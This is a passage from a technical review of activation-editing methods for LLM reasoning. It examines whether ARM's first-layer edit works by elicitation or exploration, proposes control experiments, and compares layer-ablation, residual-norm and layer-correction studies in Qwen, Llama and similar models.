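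Elicitation predicts this, since a model with a longer limit finishes more answers on its own and leaves fewer for the edit to recover. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different problems and the model had used the practice problems to find the edit. But 96% of completed answers were already correct, so most of the gain under the short limit must have come from completing more answers.

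Random changes to the weights did not improve reasoning in the 4B and 9B models from the same family. The models added random noise to parts of their own weights, and the 9B model's accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. Noise in the weights affects every token in the same way and may have been far stronger than ARM's edit, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from milder noise.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, also found that activations affect the form of an answer. A small set of high-impact activations in the last few layers strongly influenced answer length and how often the model checked its own work. They amplified these activations and added "wait" tokens to bring out longer reasoning without training. Their edit strengthens influential activations late in the model,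 whereas ARM edits the smallest activations at the start, so the two may work differently.

ARM's results are some evidence against elicitation. BoolQ scores barely changed, but they should have improved the most if the edit made answers easier to grade, because the grader was probably rejecting many answers there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only five more MATH-500 problems with ARM, although its unusually low score without ARM suggests that it had about 78 to recover.

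ARM therefore seems unlikely to improve format in general. For the elicitation account to hold, ARM would have to change how models carry out and finish long solutions without changing their short answers.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each of the following controls would measure how much of ARM's gain remains.

| Control | Under-activation predicts | Exploration predicts | Elicitation predicts |
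|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of matched size | little or no gain | the same gain | a gain if any disturbance changes the style of answer |
| ARM on digits, operators and conjunctions only | nearly the full gain | a smaller gain, because fewer tokens change | a gain only if these tokens affect the style of answer |
| Each token gets another token's edit | little or no gain | the same gain | probably the same gain |
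| Scoring that ignores format | the same gain | the same gain | little or no gain |

To create a matched-noise control, researchers could measure how far ARM moves the first layer's feed-forward output for each token, then add a random vector of the same size to the unedited output. They should also run the unedited model at a higher temperature that matches ARM's 2-gram diversity. If the higher-temperature run gave the same pass@1 and pass@3 as ARM, ordinary sampling would be enough to explain the gains.

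The test on symbols needs a control in which ARM edits the same number of ordinary tokens. Otherwise, a smaller gain could mean only that fewer tokens changed. Swapping edits between tokens avoids this problem because every token still gets an edit of a realistic size. During generation, each new token could receive the edit that ARM computed for a randomly chosen earlier token.

To score answers regardless of format, researchers would need a much higher limit on output length, a grader that accepts any clear statement of the answer, and a way to run the model's code and return the real output. They could start with the grader, since regrading saved answers needs no new runs. They should also sort the answers that ARM corrected according to whether the original was unfinished, unreadable, dependent on invented output, or actually wrong. If most of the originals were actually wrong, elicitation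 would explain little of the gain.

These tests need more data than a test of ARM alone, because a control may remove only part of the gain. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many solutions. Detecting half of a 1.5-point gain on MATH-500 would take about 46,000 solutions per condition.

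## Whether the first layer is the right place to intervene

ARM edits the first layer because the effect of slashes on activations is clearest there. Shi and colleagues don't report testing ARM in any other layer, so their results can't show whether editing a different one would work better.

### The reason for choosing the first layer

Shi and colleagues chose the first layer based on plots of attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In layer 1, the original tokens receive clearly less attention when the prompt contains slashes. In layers 2 and 3, attention with slashes has no regular relationship to attention without them. Shi and colleagues suggest that by those layers the residual stream has mixed in so much information from the text that the slashes' direct effect is hard to see, and they conclude that the first layer is the most critical for observing and using the effect.

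The slashes take some attention from the original tokens in every layer, so the plots don't show that dilution stops after layer 1. In layers 2 and 3, however, the loss is uneven. Their attention scores come from vectors that layer 1 has already changed, so some original tokens can gain attention while others lose it.

The evidence is also narrow, since the comparison covers only three of the 28 layers in one model. According to another part of the appendix, the models behave as in layer 1 "in the most layers", but the captions of the plots cited there give head numbers, so "layers" may be a mistake for "heads".

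More importantly, this is a reason to study slashes in the first layer, but ARM doesn't use slashes. The best layer for observing their effect may not be the best for editing gate activations. Shi and colleagues leave deeper layers to future work.

### Removing one layer at a time

Removing a layer shows how much a model depends on it. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training and Invariant*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. They set all the attention and feed-forward weights in a layer to zero, so the residual stream passed through unchanged, and then tested the model. They repeated this for every layer in four versions of each model: base, instruction-tuned, distilled from a stronger model, and trained with reinforcement learning. Both instruction-tuned versions are among the seven models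 in the ARM paper.

Qwen could not produce coherent text after the researchers removed its "Layer 1", and neither could Llama after they removed its first two layers. Removing only the feed-forward part of an early layer also caused complete failure, while removing only the attention heads did less damage. The paper numbers the first layer 0 in another experiment, so Qwen's "Layer 1" may be the second layer. Either layer would be consistent with Busigin and Pinter's finding that the first two feed-forward layers help assemble words.

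*ZeroTuning* (2025), a training-free method that adjusts how much attention the first input token receives, also has its strongest effects in early layers. Edits there can therefore affect performance, but most changes to an essential part of the model are likely to be harmful. Neither result suggests that random changes to small gate activations would be an exception.

Mathematics depended most on much later layers. Removing layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of 32 in Llama, lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60–80%. The same layers mattered in all four versions of each model and at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10–30%.

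The models still wrote fluently without these layers. In one GSM8K-style problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly found that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model also chose the right steps, but it wrote that 20/8 is 4 and that 480/60 is 96.

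In both examples, the plan remained intact but the arithmetic was wrong. These layers may therefore carry out calculations more than they organise the reasoning, although two examples are not enough to establish this. Such a role would also help explain the contrast with TriviaQA, whose short answers involve no calculation.

Nepal and colleagues also clustered the tokens of a long mathematics prompt by the similarity of their vectors at each layer, then compared each layer's clusters with those after the first layer. The overlap fell most sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, close to the layers that mattered most for mathematics. They suggest that early layers group similar tokens, such as digits, and that these later layers relate tokens of different types. The analysis used a single prompt for mathematics, and they call it exploratory.

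Removal experiments can show that a model needs a layer, but not that the layer could work better. Layer 23 could already be doing its arithmetic as well as it can, and the errors could come from poor input. An edit in the first layer could then help by improving that input. But in Qwen, the edit's effect would have to persist through more than 20 layers before it reached the one that mattered most in the experiments.

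### Vector size in the last quarter of layers

Other evidence also points to later layers. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of reasoning in a model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large set. The researchers trained one for each layer on the model's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. They had the model answer each question both with written reasoning and directly, then picked the five features in each layer whose activity differed most between the two kinds of answer.

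In the Qwen3 models, these features were much more active in roughly the last quarter of the layers, where the L2 norm of the residual stream also rose. In two Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the change came later, in the last few layers.

Across all layers, the rank correlation between vector length and feature activity was 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the residual stream normally grows with depth, and any two quantities that grow with depth will have a high rank correlation. Comparing vectors at the same layer avoids this problem. In that comparison, vectors were longer when the model reasoned in writing than when it answered directly.

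Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the average vector during reasoning into a base part b, which it shares with direct answers, and a reasoning part r:

|b + r|² = |b|² + |r|² + 2|b||r| cos θ

If b and r are nearly perpendicular, cos θ is close to zero and adding r to b must produce a longer vector. The measured lengths were about 186 for b and 117 for r, with a cosine of 0.057, so the combined vector has a length of about 225, which is 21% longer than b alone.

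However, the same algebra applies to anything the model adds in a nearly perpendicular direction. If a model answered in French or in verse, the added part could lengthen the vector just as much, so we can't tell from length alone whether the model is reasoning.

To test whether the long vectors matter, the researchers shrank some of them to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they shrank the same share of vectors, chosen at random. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy when they shrank the vectors of 1% of the tokens in each of those layers. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA here is the larger main set, not Diamond.

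| Benchmark | Unedited | Random vectors shrunk | Long vectors shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.3 | 43.3 | 30.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 |
| BBH | 85.3 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| GPQA | 58.8 | 46.8 | 11.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 60.2 | 50.9 |

Shrinking the long vectors did more damage on every benchmark. But 11.4% on GPQA is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. In one published example, shrinking long vectors at 91 of 2,048 tokens reduced the output to repeated dollar signs. Shrinking vectors at 271 randomly chosen tokens garbled the text, but the model still reached the right answer. The long vectors therefore seem necessary for coherent text in general, and damage to reasoning would follow from that.

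### Three methods based on vector size

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into three methods that need no training or extra data. Two of them edit the model's vectors at peaks, which are tokens whose vectors are unusually long compared with others in the same answer. The threshold is the upper quartile of the vector lengths plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. If the quartiles are 200 and 240, any token whose vector is longer than 300 is a peak.

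- **Layer recursion** runs the layer again on its own output at a peak, which gives the model extra computation for that token. In a test on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, three repetitions looked safe, while a fourth was likely to make the vector longer than any the model normally produces.
- **State steering** stores long vectors from earlier in the same answer. At a new peak, it finds the stored vector that points in the most similar direction and adds a multiple of it to the current one.
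- **Response selection** generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest total vector length. It changes nothing inside the model.

The researchers tested five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and the two distilled Llama models. They report an average relative improvement of 4.51% across all benchmarks and 9.13% on challenging tasks such as AIME. These are percentages of the original score, so they are larger than the gains in points. The next table shows the gain in points, averaged across the seven models, for the two methods that edit vectors. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K.

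| Benchmark | Layer recursion | State steering |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +7.0 | +5.8 |
| AIME 2025 | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| GPQA | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| BBH | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| GSM-Plus | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The AIME gains are less certain than the paper suggests. The paper describes eight runs of each test, which would give 240 answers on each exam. But 13 of the 14 AIME scores with layer recursion match whole numbers of correct answers out of 60, as two runs would produce. With eight runs, only about a quarter of the scores should match. The unedited Qwen3-4B also scores 72.8% on AIME in the shrinking experiment, but averages 58.3% over the two exams in the layer recursion experiment. The higher figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, layer recursion's average of 65.0% would be lower than the unedited model's score.

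The MMLU-Pro gains are more convincing. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so gains of 1.2 to 4.2 points are well outside the usual noise, and all seven models improved with both methods. Many of the questions need calculation, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether the methods leave recall intact. Still, the edits seem to help with a broad range of questions, which differs from the pattern Shi and colleagues claim for ARM.

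The researchers also ran the kind of control that ARM lacks, repeating state steering with other signals in place of vector length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% unedited, 66.7% with vector length as the signal, 65.0% with sparse autoencoder features, and 56.7% with either of two measures of the model's confidence in the next token. With 30 questions the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that an arbitrary signal wouldn't have produced the same gain.

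Response selection is harder to assess because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, the method adds up vector lengths over the whole answer in the last two-thirds of the layers. In the appendix, it adds up only the peaks, over the last third of the answer and the last quarter of the layers. The first version would favour long answers, since every extra token adds to the total.

### How later layers could undo an early edit

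Even if the first layer is a good place for an edit, later layers may counteract it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured, for each token, the cosine similarity between what one layer adds to the residual stream (its combined attention and feed-forward output) and what the next layer adds. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite.

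Averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text, the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers was around −0.2. It was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, with a low of −0.4. If both outputs have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. All of ARM's test models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

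These values are far from what chance would produce. The cosine of two random vectors with 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. The researchers also compared neighbouring layers' outputs for different tokens, which accounts for the directions that each layer favours. In that comparison, −0.1 was still about three standard deviations from the mean.

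A negative cosine doesn't prove that the second layer is reacting to the first, so the researchers tested this by multiplying one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 and measuring how the next layer responded. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor. When they removed a layer's output completely, the next layer often produced output in the same direction, partly replacing what was missing. This replacement was strongest in the earlier layers they tested.

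The test rescaled a whole layer's output, so its result is relevant to uniform rescaling, the control that ARM still needs. The result suggests that the next layer would partly cancel an increase in the size of the first layer's output. In the ten-channel example, ARM's change is mostly perpendicular to the original feed-forward output, so the test doesn't show how the next layer would respond to that change.

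A further analysis gives a better idea. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input and split the response into separate directions. If an edit Δ lies along a direction with response factor μ, the amount left in the residual stream after the next layer is

Δ + μΔ = (1 + μ)Δ.

A factor of −1 cancels the edit, 0 leaves it unchanged and 0.5 increases it by half. About 3,000 of the 4,096 factors were negative. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the factors for the main directions of the first layer's output clustered near −1 and 0.5, so the next layer was cancelling some directions and strengthening others.

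Whether ARM's edit grows or shrinks depends on which directions it changes. If it is spread randomly over many directions, it will shrink in most of them, though often only slightly. If it lies mainly in the strengthened directions, a small edit could grow.

### Corrections at digits and punctuation

This pattern is relevant to the claim that ARM strengthens digits and operators. Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 texts and, at each token, counted a correction every time the cosine between neighbouring layers fell below −0.1. Numbers, dates, brackets and other punctuation had some of the highest counts. The token "4" averaged 11.9 corrections and the percent sign 11.7, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". They suggest that tokens whose meaning depends on context need more correction. For example, "202" could be a number by itself, the start of a year or the end of 1,808,202.

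The researchers hypothesize that one layer produces several possible readings of a token and the next removes those that don't fit. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis and have not tested it directly. If it is right, amplifying a digit's early activations could strengthen wrong readings as easily as right ones, leaving the following layers with more to remove.

The evidence on digits comes from essays, memos and letters rather than mathematics. Part of it seems to come from a date at the start of every conversation. "Jul" and "Today" each occurred 100 times in the 100 texts, with the same count every time. A year in that date would add to the totals for "202" and "4". Repeating the count on MATH-500 solutions would show whether digits in calculations behave the same way.

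The correction was most active in layers 4 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper doesn't specifically establish that layer 2 corrects layer 1. ARM's edit may pass through the next few layers largely intact and be corrected more strongly later. But the correction was specific to neighbouring layers, so those later layers might not correct an edit made in layer 1.

The edit could still be useful even if later layers correct it. Layer 2 reads the edited vector before it can cancel anything, and its attention passes information from that vector to other tokens. Those effects could last after the original change is gone. Partial correction could also explain why knowledge scores hold steady after an edit to thousands of activations, but it would make the improvement in reasoning harder to explain.

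Measuring this would be simple. Researchers could run the same text with and without ARM, subtract the residual streams at each layer and calculate how much of the original edit remains:

share remaining at layer k = (D_k · D_1) / |D_1|²

D_k is the difference between the two runs after layer k, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A value of 1 means the edit is still fully present in its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The total size of D_k should also be reported, because an edit can disappear from its original direction while its side effects grow. Comparing digits with ordinary words would show whether ARM's changes last where they are supposed to help.

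### Edits at other depths

Researchers have reported gains from edits at many depths, so a gain from editing the first layer doesn't show that this layer is special. The methods also have different requirements.

| Method | Where it acts | What it needs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM (Shi and colleagues) | first layer | settings that vary by model and benchmark | 1.5 points on MATH-500, on average |
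| Layer recursion (Zhang and colleagues) | tokens where vector length peaks, with a focus on late layers | extra computation at those tokens | 7.0 points on AIME 2024, on average |
| Reasoning direction (Hong and colleagues) | one layer, with the clearest direction in the middle layers | questions sorted into reasoning and recall | 1.9 points on GSM8K, on average |
| Removing a direction linked to unfinished answers (Fan and colleagues) | layer 8 of 64 | 40 of the model's own answers, half of them unfinished | 1.1 points on new problems with the longer limit |

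These gains aren't directly comparable because the models and tests differ. Layer recursion also used stronger models and more computation than ARM. Every method except ARM uses a measured signal to guide the edit, such as a difference between two groups of answers or the length of a vector. ARM's only signal is that an activation is small.

A later edit from the group that developed ARM (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) acts at a different location, after the layer where massive activations arise. Massive activations are a few entries in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. This edit also shifts knowledge scores slightly, so it doesn't clearly separate reasoning from recall either.

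Running ARM in each layer of one model would directly test whether the first layer is the right place to intervene. A fair comparison would need the same number of settings in each layer and edits of similar size relative to the residual stream, which grows with depth.

As with ARM's settings, the researchers would have to choose the best layer on separate problems. If each MATH-500 score has a random error of 1.5 points, the best of 28 layers would appear to gain about 3 points on average even if ARM did nothing.

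If ARM produced a real gain only when applied to the first layer, that would support the link with diluted attention. Similar gains at many layers would suggest that the location hardly matters, and would fit better with a general effect of noise or a change in answer style. If the gain were largest near layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 to 18 in Llama, ARM would more likely be affecting the calculations themselves.
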